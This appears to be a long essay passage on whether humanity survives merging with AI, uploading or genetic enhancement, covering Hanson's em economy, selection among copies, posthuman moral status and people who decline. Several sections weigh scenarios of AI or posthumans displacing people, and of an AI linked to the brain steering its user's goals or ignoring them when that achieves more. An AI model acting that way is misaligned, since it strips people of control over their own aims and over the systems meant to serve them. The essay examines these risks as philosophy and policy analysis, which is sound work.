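Chess suggests that human judgment can go on improving a machine's results even after the machine plays better than any person. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of humans and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at directing the computers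 and comparing their suggestions.

That advantage lasted for years after Deep Blue's victory but faded as chess programs improved. A player who overrules a leading program today usually chooses a worse move. Top-level games in correspondence chess, where the rules allow computers, now nearly always end in draws.

Chess is unusually well suited to machines because it has fixed rules and an undisputed way of winning. Human judgment may stay useful for longer in work where people disagree about what counts as success, such as raising children or running a city. Even in chess, where machines took over the role of finding the best move, people went on playing each other because they wanted to play and to watch other people play.

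### The cell and its mitochondria

Phoenix's advice to eat the AI recalls an event in evolution more than a billion years ago. Two kinds of microbe, an archaeon and a bacterium, joined to form the complex cell from which all animals and plants descend. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

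The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in 2025 that humans and AI might one day form a single evolutionary individual in a similar way. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), humans could supply reproduction and energy while AI handled information. The two biologists see early signs of this in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on whom people meet and what jobs they get. Hochberg says such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy but formed more complex and stable kinds of life. That is little comfort to people, who, unlike cells, might lose something they care about when they become part of a larger individual.

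Depending on AI would not be enough to create a new individual. According to Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, human-AI units would each have to reproduce as a whole, vary from one another, and pass on their differences to their offspring. Natural selection could then favor some units over others.

If every child received an AI copied from the ones its parents used, including what those AIs had learned about the family, some families' AIs might be better than others at keeping children healthy or finding them partners. If those children then had more children than others did, and passed their AIs on to them, the successful combinations of family and AI would spread. Rainey regards this as the clearest way for a new individual to arise. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already pointed out that the AI's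 side of reproduction would only require copying algorithms from one device to another.

Today's AI systems don't meet the conditions, because companies retrain their models and release them to everyone, so a child's AI usually inherits nothing from the parents' AI. Rainey treats such systems as part of the environment in which humans evolve. AIs that copied themselves and evolved separately could also form a partnership with humans, much as the two microbes did, but the partners' interests might conflict.

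Inheritance through families would also be slow. A human generation takes 25 years or more, and a single software update could erase the differences selection had built up. Rainey's example of businesses is more worrying because selection among them could happen faster. A company might store its routines, training methods and ways of making decisions in an AI, then copy the AI into new branches that recruit new staff. Branches that produced successful copies would multiply. Rainey expects such organizations to select, train and keep people by how well they comply with the AI's routines.

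Rainey warns against taking comfort from the comparison with cells, which might seem to favor Phoenix because the microbe usually described as the host became the nucleus. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition will end up in control. Control tends to go to the part best able to coordinate information, development and reproduction, and in a human-AI unit that might not be the human part.

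Mitochondria are subordinate but not vestigial, since the cell would die without them. The comparison describes a milder fate than the one Milford feared. But humans would be as secure as mitochondria only while the AI needed them for energy and reproduction, and machines that could build power stations and copy themselves would not need people for either.

### Humans as the source of goals

The most natural reply is that people would still decide what the merged system was for. In the future that Hyperdimensional describes, an individual's success depends less on technical skill than on the goals they choose. Choosing a goal takes few bits and may not be needed often, so a slow brain can direct a fast machine as long as it doesn't have to approve every step. If the human share of the original 100 hours were only six minutes of choosing the goal, the AI could finish the rest in another six,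 making the whole job about 500 times faster.

This reply answers the argument from speed, but it is weaker against an AI that can predict what people want. Hyperdimensional suggests that an AI with enough access to the brain might describe a user's desires better than the user can. Asking the user would then add no information. Still, a wife who knows exactly how her husband will vote isn't entitled to cast his vote, and people could insist on keeping the same kind of authority over machines that understood them perfectly.

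People might not be able to exercise that authority. A device that can stimulate the brain could influence the goals it is supposed to serve, possibly without the user noticing. The AI must also keep acting on human goals when it could achieve more by ignoring them, and a brain-computer interface does not ensure that it will. If engineers know how to build an AI that reliably serves people, it could do so as a separate system, without surgery. Otherwise, connecting the AI to people's brains gives it more ways to influence them. This is a serious weakness in Altman's hope that merging would put humans and AI on one team.

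### Enhancing the brain

Another reply is that the brain needn't stay as it is. On November 17, 2026, Neuralink received a US patent for an interface made partly of living cells. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) explains that technicians would grow neurons outside the body and lay them on the brain's surface, and the neurons would then grow into the brain. Electrodes or a camera would read their activity, and light would send signals back. The patent shows that an interface could consist partly of new brain tissue, though not that the method works in people.

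More tissue would not necessarily make the brain faster. Jiang points out that mammal brains have grown several thousandfold over evolution while their main rhythms have hardly changed, perhaps because brains have to stay synchronized with muscles. An implant also could not simply install a skill. A concert pianist's pattern of brain activity fits that pianist's hands, hearing and years of practice, and would not fit somebody else's.

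Even a large improvement would help only for a while. If enhancement doubled the speed of human judgment, the 100-hour job would take 2.6 hours instead of 5.1, but an AI working alone would still need only six minutes. The brain would have to keep improving as fast as the AI, which living cells almost certainly can't do. Engineers could replace the cells with faster artificial parts, but that would turn the merger into gradual uploading, with the doubts about whether the person survives it.

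### Laws that require a human

Governments could also require a human role. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and override their decisions. Laws can preserve a human job long after machines make it unnecessary. In 1949, New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own gasoline, and it kept the ban for decades after self-service became normal elsewhere.

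But an attendant at a gas pump costs drivers very little. A rule that made a country's companies 50 times slower than their foreign rivals would be much harder to keep, unless other countries adopted it too. Such a rule would be easier to defend if it covered only a few important decisions, such as launching weapons or changing the law, where people might accept a delay of days to keep control.

A law can also require a person's approval without ensuring that they exercise judgment. If an AI makes 1,000 decisions an hour and an official has to approve each one, the official has 3.6 seconds per decision. By Zheng and Meister's estimate, a person can process 36 bits in that time, which is barely enough to take in a short sentence and too little to find a mistake in the AI's reasoning. To give people a real role, the law would have to limit how many decisions the system made, or reserve certain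 questions for people to settle at their own pace. This is probably the most reliable of the three replies because it doesn't depend on the brain being better than the machine at anything, though it does depend on people using their political power while they still have it.

### When a merger would become a replacement

In the test case of merger within a lifetime, everyone joins their brain to an AI so closely that nobody thinks alone. A vestigial brain would not fit that description. *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) distinguishes five levels of integration between a person and an AI, from using a tool to sharing a mind. A navigation app may be indispensable to a driver and still be only an aid. At the highest level, the person and the AI would maintain a common memory of events that each could revise. That memory would guide thought and action in many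 areas while remaining responsive to the person's goals. Shi says nobody has established that any such system exists.

By this standard, a person whose brain contributed nothing would remain separate from the greater mind. They would have no more claim to a share in the AI's achievements than a passenger has to the pilot's skill.

Humanity could still survive in this situation. People would have human bodies and children, and might spend good lives on friendship, music and chess. But AIs would have taken over humans' current place in the world, even though nobody had died or stopped being human. If people later stopped having children, the rest of the system could carry on unchanged. People would have merged with machines to avoid being displaced by separate AIs, but the result would be much the same.

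## Whether competition among uploaded minds would wear away human traits

Slow brains could make people dispensable in a merger. Uploads would avoid this problem because engineers could run them on faster computers. Engineers could also copy an upload in moments, edit it and delete it. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) that cheap copying would let natural selection reshape human values far faster than it does now.

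### Why copying changes selection

Natural selection already acts on people, but slowly. Children take about two decades to raise, inherit only half of each parent's genes, and often reject their parents' values. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. If their descendants all kept having families that large, they would eventually outnumber everyone else, but the world usually changes too quickly for such a trend to last that long.

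A copy of an upload would have all the original's memories, skills and values, and could start work at once. The number of copies would then depend mostly on who was willing to pay for them. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. A lender offers to fund a copy of her, which will repay the loan out of its wages, and she agrees because she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. The same reasoning applies to every further copy, and each one adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their pay, until the wage reaches the least that any equally able upload will accept. A large fraction of all contract lawyers are then copies of the upload who would accept the least. The other lawyers have become a small minority without changing their minds about what a decent wage is.

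Lenders would speed this up by seeking capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay. Uploads who made copies just because they liked having company would multiply for a while and then run short of money. Hanson expected the uploads who earned the best return on their investments to win in the long run, and to give up "frills" that did not add enough to their productivity.

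### Hanson's economy of uploads

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes this society in detail ("em" is Hanson's word for an emulated mind). He estimates that wages would fall to between one and four times the cost of running a mind once about 1,000 uploaded people were competing for jobs and engineers had found about 1,000 useful adjustments to uploaded minds. Most wages would go to 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original person. These originals would be about as exceptional as Olympic gold medalists are today. Their copies would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, living through almost three years in a day. The economy would double every few weeks, and the whole era might last only one or two calendar years.

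Short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs", would do most of the work. A spur starts when the working day does and ends or retires by the close of it. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), Scott Alexander gives the example of an uploaded surgeon who has one good night's sleep. The hospital saves the rested mind and starts a copy of it. When the copy gets tired, the hospital deletes it and starts another, so no copy ever needs to sleep. Hanson expects uploads to think of a spur's end much as people think of a party they were too drunk to remember. Uploads who thought of it as death would refuse to make spurs, and employers would hire the ones who didn't mind.

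Hanson does not think these lives would be miserable. Uploads might work 12 hours of each day they experienced, and they would have little money to spare, but they need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. He also thinks they would remain recognizably human. Engineers would have copied the brain without understanding most of it, so they could make only limited changes. The brain's complexity also makes it unlikely that uploads would lose any major human capacity altogether. They would be more likely to lose some of the inclination to make art, have sex or raise children. The most deeply rooted traits, such as those that support social life, would last longest.

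This protection lasts only as long as the ignorance does, and Alexander expects brain science to advance quickly once researchers can experiment on thousands of copies and restore any they damage. Losing an inclination may also matter as much as losing a capacity. A population that could compose music but never wanted to would still have the capacity for art that Frick prizes, but it would have no new music.

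The economist Bryan Caplan objects in Econlib (2016) that the uploads might be unlike ordinary people from the start. Employers could choose anyone to copy, so they would choose the most "robot-like" people, who work constantly, have almost no personal life and never complain. Hanson instead expects uploads to be married, religious and agreeable, because productive people tend to be. Which of them is right depends on whether marriage helps people work or is just more common among people who already work well. If it is just more common among them, employers could select for diligence without selecting for marriage.

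### What might not pay

According to Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Bostrom warned in his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution" that unrestrained competition among emulated minds could largely remove happiness, humor and conscious experience from the future.

Leisure and play are at risk for the same reason. They presumably evolved because they helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, and they may not help an upload earn a living. When wages are close to the cost of running a mind, even a small difference in earnings has a large effect on how much an upload can spend on new copies. Suppose an upload costs $90 a day to run and earns $100, which leaves $10 for copying. If it gives up an hour of play and earns 10 percent more, or $110, it has $20 left, twice as much as before.

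Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he suggests that artificial minds might outsource more and more of their thinking. An uploaded accountant, for example, might rent one program to do arithmetic, another to remember clients, a third to judge risks and a fourth to decide when to use the others. Each would be cheaper than the part of the accountant's mind that used to do its job. Eventually a firm could buy the same programs and do without the accountant. The economy might keep growing even if no one in it was conscious.

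Nobody knows whether consciousness is dispensable in this way. Chalmers's argument that consciousness would survive the replacement of neurons offers little reassurance, because it concerns artificial parts that preserve the brain's organization. A collection of rented programs could be organized quite differently and still do the accounts. Happiness may be safer, since contented workers might work harder. But Alexander points out that an employer that controlled its workers' reward centers could make them want nothing except their task. These workers might be very happy but have lost almost everything else that people care about.

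Alexander illustrates where this could lead with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with a program. Its shareholders are now banks that also run on algorithms, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other such companies. Every replacement increased profits, but the company's products no longer benefit any person. Alexander sees Hanson's world as an early step in this direction.

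### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman thinks competition would favor "superorganisms", loyal groups of related uploads whose members are each ready to be deleted to serve the group's aims, much as a bee will die defending its hive. The members would not need bizarre beliefs to accept this. Some might agree with Parfit that what matters is psychological continuity, rather than identity. Others might resemble a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if other copies of her could take up her projects.

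Such a group could save a mind when it was most alert and use a fresh copy for every short task, which Shulman thinks might multiply output severalfold. It could teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the one that learned best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. It could also test a saved mind's loyalty exhaustively, then run copies of it and delete each one before its experiences could change its values.

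Shulman extends the argument to war. Suppose one country can destroy another with a surprise attack, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a catastrophe for ordinary citizens, whereas a superorganism would lose only copies it could soon replace, so it might attack. Even a country that disliked superorganisms might therefore feel forced to permit them.

Hanson disagrees. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that successful organizations tend to share values closely within a team but much less across a nation. Copies that do different jobs will learn different things, and what they learn may be hard to combine in a single mind. A group that kept returning to one saved version would lose much of that learning. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains from cooperation more cheaply. For instance, the original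 could agree before a copy is made that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

This is a good reason to doubt that a superorganism would take over the world. But Hanson's contracts also work only with minds that will accept an early end, so under either system selection would weaken people's attachment to their own lives.

### How fast a variant could spread

Suppose that 1% of uploads have some profitable trait, such as never wanting a day off, and that the ratio of these variants to other uploads grows by 10% with each round of copying. The ratio starts at 1 to 99. If *s* is the advantage per round, here 0.1, then after *n* rounds

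ratio = (1 + *s*)ⁿ / 99.

The variants become the majority when this ratio passes 1, which happens in the 49th round. In that round the ratio rises from 0.98 to 1.08, and the variants' share of all uploads rises from 49.5% to 52%.

| Advantage per round | Rounds to reach a majority | Rounds to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,598 | 9,195 |
| 1% | 462 | 924 |
| 10% | 49 | 97 |
| 50% | 12 | 23 |
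| 100% | 7 | 14 |

With human generations of 25 years, 49 rounds would take more than 1,200 years. The same 49 rounds would take less than a year if employers replaced their copies every week, and seven weeks if they used a new set of spurs every day. The change would also be easy to overlook at first, because the variants would be only 6% of uploads after 20 rounds and 15% after 30.

The calculation assumes the advantage stays the same, which it might not. If nearly everyone worked without a break, the few minds that still daydreamed might have ideas no one else had, and employers would pay more for their work. A trait that becomes more valuable as it becomes rarer can settle at a low level without disappearing.

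### Whether rules could stop it

Now suppose a government acts after 30 rounds, taxing the variants so that they can afford no more copies than anyone else. Their advantage falls to zero and their share stays at 15%. To bring them back down to 1%, the government would have to put them at a disadvantage as large as their earlier advantage for another 30 rounds. If it only cut their advantage from 10% to 1%, they would still reach a majority, but after 175 more rounds instead of 19.

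Another weakness of a rule that covers only some countries is that uploads elsewhere could come to outnumber those it covers. If a country with 1% of the world's uploads rejected the rule, and its upload population grew 10% a round relative to everyone else's, it would have most of the world's uploads after 49 rounds.

For this reason, Shulman considers a "singleton", a single system of global governance strong enough to control such competition. He thinks superorganisms could make one easier to build. Rival powers could send joint inspection teams, made up of copies from each side, into one another's territory. Regularly resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved state would prevent them from carrying secrets home. The same methods could provide a police force that never wavered in defending a liberal constitution, or one that kept a dictatorship in power forever.

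Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that without regulation, the values of governments and voters would lose out to "whatever is most reproductively fit in the very short run". They want rules on how digital minds reproduce, and they do not think each copy's consent is enough, because copying one unusually compliant person could create an enormous exploited underclass. Enforcement would require access to privately owned computers. They suggest using digital inspectors who would report any crime and forget everything else they saw.

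Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent this kind of copying, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. The arithmetic gives some grounds for hope, since a rule that removed the advantage early would leave nearly everyone unchanged. But an authority that could inspect every computer on Earth could also decide which kinds of mind were allowed to multiply, and people would have to trust it not to use that power to select against human traits.

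### Whether human traits would pay their way

Perhaps no rule is needed to protect human traits, because many of them are useful. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, Hanson estimates that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. At those rates, an upload should spend roughly a tenth of its working day on breaks. Humor and friendship may help a team stay together, and a workforce of near-identical copies could do badly at jobs that need a variety of ideas.

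But usefulness protects a trait only until someone finds a more efficient way to get the same benefit. Sleep is useful to a surgeon, yet Alexander's hospital gets all the benefits from a single night of it. Friendship would also be at risk if engineers could make copies trust each other without it. So usefulness would probably slow the loss of human traits, and the traits whose workings are hardest to understand would last longest.

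### Whether AI would get there first

Hanson's forecast assumes that AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. He had informally asked AI researchers how far their specialties had advanced toward human ability in 20 years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way. He inferred that human-level AI was centuries off. Alexander replied in 2016 that engineers usually build a technology before they understand its biological equivalent; the Wright brothers' first airplane, for example, did not flap its wings.

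Alexander's reply has held up much better than Hanson's assumption. As of late 2026, AI can do much of the skilled work, such as programming, that Hanson expected employers to need uploads for. Brain mapping has got only as far as complete maps of fruit fly brains. AI may well speed up the remaining research, but then uploads would arrive in an economy that AI already dominated.

Uploads would also be expensive to run. A 2026 essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that one upload would need about 20,000 advanced AI chips, which rent for about $2 an hour each. That comes to $40,000 an hour, against about $200 for a senior human professional. The upload could run at perhaps five times human speed, far short of the 1,000 times Hanson imagined. The upload would take several hours to write a 2,000-word memo that an AI could write for a few cents. These figures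 are rough, and engineers might find much cheaper ways to run an upload. But even if the cost fell a thousandfold, to $40 an hour, the upload's memo would still cost over a thousand times as much as the AI's.

Hanson's economy is therefore unlikely to develop as he described. An employer who can rent an AI has little reason to use copies of an uploaded lawyer, and if uploads can't earn wages, competition for wages can't select among them. They might live on savings or public support and keep their hobbies.

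This removes only one kind of selection. Uploads who enjoyed having copies of themselves could still multiply until there was not enough support for everyone. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a universal safety net for digital minds would soon need limits on reproduction. Uploads who wanted to do important work might edit themselves in ways that made them more like the AIs they had to compete with. Those who did not edit themselves might keep every human trait but have very little influence on what happened next.

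### From transformation to replacement

In the test case where everyone uploads within a year, the uploads at first have their old memories, friends and quarrels. If they are conscious, both the capacities view and the shared-history view count this as a transformation. Suppose they then have to compete with one another. Lenders fund copies of the hardest workers, and after a while few uploads want a day off. Some pay to have their interest in music turned down, and copies of those people do well. Firms start to replace parts of their workers' minds with cheaper programs, and in the end no one is left who feels anything. Humanity has been replaced, although no one proposed replacing it and people decided only whether to take a loan, accept a job or buy a cheaper service.

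Hanson asks readers who dislike his uploads to look at the world from the uploads' point of view before disowning them, as parents should before disowning a child. This is reasonable advice about the early stages, when the uploads are hard-working people who remember a human childhood and enjoy their jobs. It becomes less persuasive later, because competition would have selected minds that approved of their situation however much had been lost. Their contentment would be good for them, but it would not be evidence that humanity had survived.

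Even a person who was sure of surviving the procedure would have reason to ask, before uploading, who would be allowed to make copies and on what terms. If the only limit on copying was what the copies could earn, even a perfectly faithful upload might have successors within a few years that shared none of the traits it had preserved.

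## What would happen to people who decline

Some people would refuse to upload on any terms, and others would refuse implants, or altered genes for their children. The four test cases leave these people out, because in each case the same thing happens to everyone. A real population would probably divide. The people who declined might live in a world that others ran, but as long as they went on having children, *Homo sapiens* would not be extinct in any sense.

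### How one population could become several

Genetic enhancement could eventually produce a new species, as Rueda explains in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity* (2022). When clinics edit eggs, sperm or embryos, later generations inherit the changes and can add more. Enhanced people's genomes might in time differ so much from those of unenhanced people that the two groups could not have healthy children together.

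Clinics might introduce new versions of two genes that work well only as a pair. If one parent has the new versions and the other has the old ones, their child inherits a set from each and may be perfectly healthy. But that child's own children might inherit the new version of only one gene and be ill. Thousands of such pairs could make mixed families almost impossible. However, the clinics that caused the problem could probably correct it in the embryo, so genes alone need not prevent a mixed couple from having children.

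Social separation may matter more. People tend to marry someone they meet at school or work, and enhanced children who learned five times as fast would probably go to different schools from other children. In his 1997 book *Remaking Eden*, the biologist Lee Silver imagined Americans dividing in this way into the "GenRich" and the "Naturals", who eventually could not have children together and did not want to.

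Differences in speed could separate people even more completely. In his essay *Cyborgs v ‘holdout humans’*, Anders Sandberg, who studies human enhancement, expects software minds to think perhaps millions of times faster than brains. At a million times human speed, an upload would live through nine and a half years during a five-minute talk with her brother. At 1,000 times, the speed Hanson thinks typical, a month-long election campaign would last her 82 years. She could slow down to visit her brother, but she would fall behind her colleagues during the visit.

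Sandberg thinks the most likely future is that humanity splits into many species. Even if enhancement becomes as cheap as a mobile phone, he expects some people to refuse it on principle and take pride in being normal. Their descendants would be one species among several, and would call themselves the "real humans". He pictures a small number of them in the year one million, living on an Earth that has mostly returned to wilderness, while trillions of artificial minds run in the Sahara and in orbit around the Sun.

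### A duty to create better successors

All this could happen without anyone intending it, because parents wanted healthy and clever children. Rueda asks whether people ought to intend it. Savulescu has argued that people having a child should choose the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda applies this to humanity as a whole and arrives at the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity, a duty to direct enhancement toward posthumans whose lives are substantially more valuable than human ones.

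For a strict utilitarian, this duty could extend to letting the human species die out. If a posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human life, six billion posthumans would have more total well-being than ten billion humans.

Rueda rejects the principle. Many people would refuse to take part, so humans and posthumans would probably live side by side, and one group might dominate or attack the other. The plan would also be unfair to everyone who bore its burdens, including laboratory animals, since the benefits would go to posthumans who might never exist. A nuclear war or an asteroid could end the project halfway. And posthumans might not value what present-day people had planned for them. They might even be dissatisfied enough to want a still better species to replace them.

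A utilitarian can reply that a long and very happy posthuman future would outweigh the harms. Rueda answers that such a future is too uncertain to rely on, which seems right. But these objections count more against converting everybody than against creating some posthumans and leaving other people alone. Utilitarianism gives a reason to add happy beings, but it gives a reason to remove less happy ones only if there isn't room for both.

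### Whether posthumans would count for more

A being's moral status is how much it counts morally in its own right. Most people think a person has a higher status than a sheep, and that this is why a farmer may kill a sheep for food but may not kill a neighbor. If posthumans had a higher status than people in the same way, they might be entitled to do things to people that people may not do to one another.

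Buchanan doubts that they would. On the view he favors, a person is a being who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it, and all persons have the same status however well they do these things. A brilliant judge has no more right to life than a muddled one. A posthuman who reasoned far better than either would be a person too, with the same status. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel similarly notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that people who feel joy and suffering more keenly than others don't normally get extra consideration.

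In discussing posthumans in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Jeff McMahan, by contrast, starts by denying that anyone is completely inviolable. Most people accept that it could be right to kill one innocent person if nothing else would prevent the murder of enough others. McMahan imagines "supra-persons", who surpass us by more than we surpass any animal, live longer and are capable of much greater well-being. If it takes 1,000 ordinary lives to justify killing one ordinary person, he finds it plausible that saving only 900 supra-persons could also justify it, and that killing one supra-person might take 1,100 ordinary lives to justify, or even 2,000.

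McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of the same abilities would not give posthumans a higher moral status than ours. But he thinks new kinds of abilities might. For instance, posthumans might experience someone else's feelings directly while still thinking about them from their own point of view, which could make them better moral judges than empathy makes us. McMahan admits that this proves nothing, but he finds the idea that nothing could ever rank above us "too congenial to be true".

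Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, is more confident. He compares moral status to the classes in a language school. Students in the intermediate class differ in ability, but only a large improvement moves a student up to the advanced class. Likewise, all humans could share one status because the differences among them are small compared with what enhancement might achieve. Agar argues that we can't describe a higher status, because anyone able to understand it would already have it, and that we should therefore defer to sincere beings who think better than we do. He expects them to recognize a higher status because three levels already exist, for rocks, sentient animals and persons, and the range of ability above us is vast.

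This is a weak basis for a prediction. Rocks have no moral status, so there are only two levels to extrapolate from, sheep and persons. Persons have a higher status than sheep because they can ask others to justify how they treat them, and they could still ask this of posthumans.

If Agar is right, though, people who declined would have much to fear. Scientists experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and posthumans might likewise be entitled to experiment on people to find treatments for posthuman diseases. People would make excellent subjects because posthumans had descended from them. Agar calls such chances of a large benefit "supreme opportunities", and he thinks they would come up much more often than the emergencies McMahan discusses. He assumes that posthumans would treat people exactly as they deserved. His complaint is against whoever created the posthumans,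 and he concludes that nobody should create them.

Whether posthumans may experiment on people who decline depends on why people may not experiment on one another now. If the reason is what each person is, the arrival of posthumans changes nothing. Agar prefers the explanation that nobody else involved has a higher status than the subject. That would mean you could lose your right not to die in a laboratory because a superior being had fallen ill, which is hard to believe.

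The Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas accepts that a higher status is possible but thinks creating posthumans might still be right. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2012), he points out that Agar bases his forecast on how people treat monkeys, which is often wrong, while assuming that posthumans would never wrong anyone. If posthumans were that just, they might owe people compensation for the harm. Even without compensation, the value of posthuman lives might outweigh the harm. Douglas imagines an observer of a world that has animals but no people. The observer could create people, which would harm the animals, and it isn't clear that this would be wrong. The comparison is instructive but incomplete, because the observer belongs to neither side, while people who created posthumans would impose the risk on neighbors who had refused to take part.

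Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues the reverse, that posthumans would have a lower moral status than ours because they would be less vulnerable. Even if everyone agreed that all persons were equal, that rule might be hard to apply. Schwitzgebel describes a mind that can split into a hundred copies and merge again later. If it split the day before an election, its unenhanced neighbors would want to know whether it had one vote or a hundred.

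### Equal status without equal liberty

In 2009 the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether enhanced people could justly give unenhanced adults a status similar to that of children, who have the same right to life as adults but can't sign contracts. Societies let people run their own lives once they are competent enough, and restrict the liberty of some people with severe intellectual disabilities. The competence required depends partly on how difficult ordinary life is, and an enhanced majority might make life far more difficult.

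If a standard mortgage came to have four thousand interacting clauses, unenhanced buyers could well ruin themselves, and the enhanced might appoint guardians to sign for them. They could defend this with the reasons people give for guardianship today. Wikler's argument is uncomfortable because most readers accept those reasons. But the enhanced would also be responsible for how complicated life had become. They could keep offering a simple mortgage, as cities build ramps beside stairs. They would have a weak case for taking away people's liberty over a difficulty they had created and could easily remove.

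### Torres on coexistence

Torres thinks ordinary people would not be around long enough to need guardians. Torres distinguishes the aim of creating or becoming posthumans from the aim of replacing humanity with them. People who want only the first hold the "coexistence view", and people who want both hold the "replacement view". Torres argues that creating or becoming posthumans would lead to humanity's replacement anyway.

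1. Posthumans would run the world, since the point of creating them is to have superior beings in charge.
2. Unenhanced humans would then have nothing to contribute to science, technology, the economy or politics.
3. They would still take up space and use finite resources, which posthumans could put to uses they thought better.
4. So posthumans would have reason to get rid of humans and no reason to keep them.
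5. Humans would therefore die out soon after posthumans took over.

Posthumans might also think it kinder to let the human species end. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as once asking whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. In an earlier Truthdig article, Torres wrote that some transhumanists call the remaining people "legacy humans", and that posthumans might keep them in pens or as pets.

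The fourth step is the most open to question. A retired grandmother may contribute nothing to the economy and live in a house her grandchildren could sell, but they don't usually want to be rid of her. Torres could answer that they love her, and that posthumans a thousand generations from now may feel nothing for us. If so, people would need some protection other than affection.

People who declined could live on the returns from any land and shares they owned, without having to be useful. In a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argued that robots who relied on the law to keep the peace among themselves would hesitate to break it in order to rob humans. But even without robbery, humans' share of the wealth could shrink. Suppose humans and posthumans each begin with half the world's wealth, and all of it earns 5% a year. The posthumans reinvest everything, while the humans spend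 enough that their wealth grows by only 2%. After a century, the humans are seven times as rich as they were at the start, but own only 5% of the total. They would live very well if the things they needed had stayed cheap, but they might have to sell their farms if posthumans had bid up the price of farmland and electricity twentyfold.

Sandberg puts more trust in the law. He compares the holdouts with the Amish, who live simply inside a far more powerful country that protects them. The Amish are flourishing, with about 400,000 members and large families, which shows that a powerful society can leave a weaker one in peace. But the Amish can vote, and they can understand the laws that protect them. Sandberg thinks that if biological humans survive today's dangers and later die out, the most likely cause will be a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and posthumans.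 Somebody would have to enforce those contracts. Sandberg expects several posthuman species, which might help, since each would have reason to object if another broke its agreements.

One commentator, writing alongside Douglas's *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (2012) in the same journal, expects that posthumans whose morals had really improved would not exploit people and would respect their wish to run their own lives. That is nearly true by definition. But engineers could make people much cleverer without making them kinder, and competition might favor the least scrupulous.

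The last hope is that there would be enough for everyone. Agar thinks people would depend on this, because posthumans would meet their own needs first. He cites Kurzweil's prediction that minds will spread through the universe until all matter and energy is used for thought, and points out that human bodies are made of matter too. But they are a tiny part of it, and the Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so posthumans who had surrounded the Sun with collectors could spare the planet and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky answered this argument, as applied to AI, in a 2024 essay, where he pointed out that a billionaire doesn't give a stranger $77 just because it is a minute fraction of his fortune.

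Yudkowsky is right that posthumans would not spare people just because doing so took few resources. But if it took so few, even slight concern for people would be enough, and posthumans who remembered human parents would probably have some. The greater danger would come earlier, while posthumans still lived on Earth and wanted the same land and power stations as everyone else. Torres's claim that humans would "obviously" die out under posthuman rule goes further than the argument supports. Humans would be at the mercy of posthumans, and a lot would depend on what they had secured while they still had something to bargain with.

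### Whether declining would be a real choice

If everyone who declines eventually gives in, there may be nobody left to protect. The Center for Genetics and Society reports that Phoenix likened brain chips to smartphones and predicted that a colleague would get a chip first and that his listeners would hold out for a time. "But eventually, you won't," he said.

Suppose two accountants compete for the same clients and one gets an implant that doubles her speed. The other has to get one too or lose his clients. Once both have implants, the advantage is gone, but whoever gave up the implant would lose clients. Smartphones put pressure even on people who weren't competing with anyone. When nearly everybody had one, banks and parking lots began to drop the alternatives.

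Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, supports merger and is deeply skeptical of regulating it, but he expects that governments will have to protect people who decline. He hopes people will be able to opt out, wholly or in part, for medical, family, religious or other personal reasons, but he worries that they won't. He argues that markets work like evolution, so people who merge will probably outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so".

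A ban on discrimination would do little for the accountant without an implant, since clients would still notice that accountants with implants work faster. An income that didn't depend on his job would help him more, as would a rule that banks and hospitals must serve people without implants.

The pressure could also fade by itself. If AI comes to do nearly all useful work without people, the accountant with the implant will lose her clients too, and no one will need an implant to earn a living. Phoenix's prediction is most plausible for the period when a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone, and nobody knows how long that will last.

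Parents decide whether to enhance a child genetically, so the child has no say, whether or not they are enhanced. A child whose parents declined may resent being the slowest in the class, and as an adult could get an implant but could not reverse the genetic decision. A community of people who decline would therefore last only if most of its children decided to stay after seeing what they were missing.

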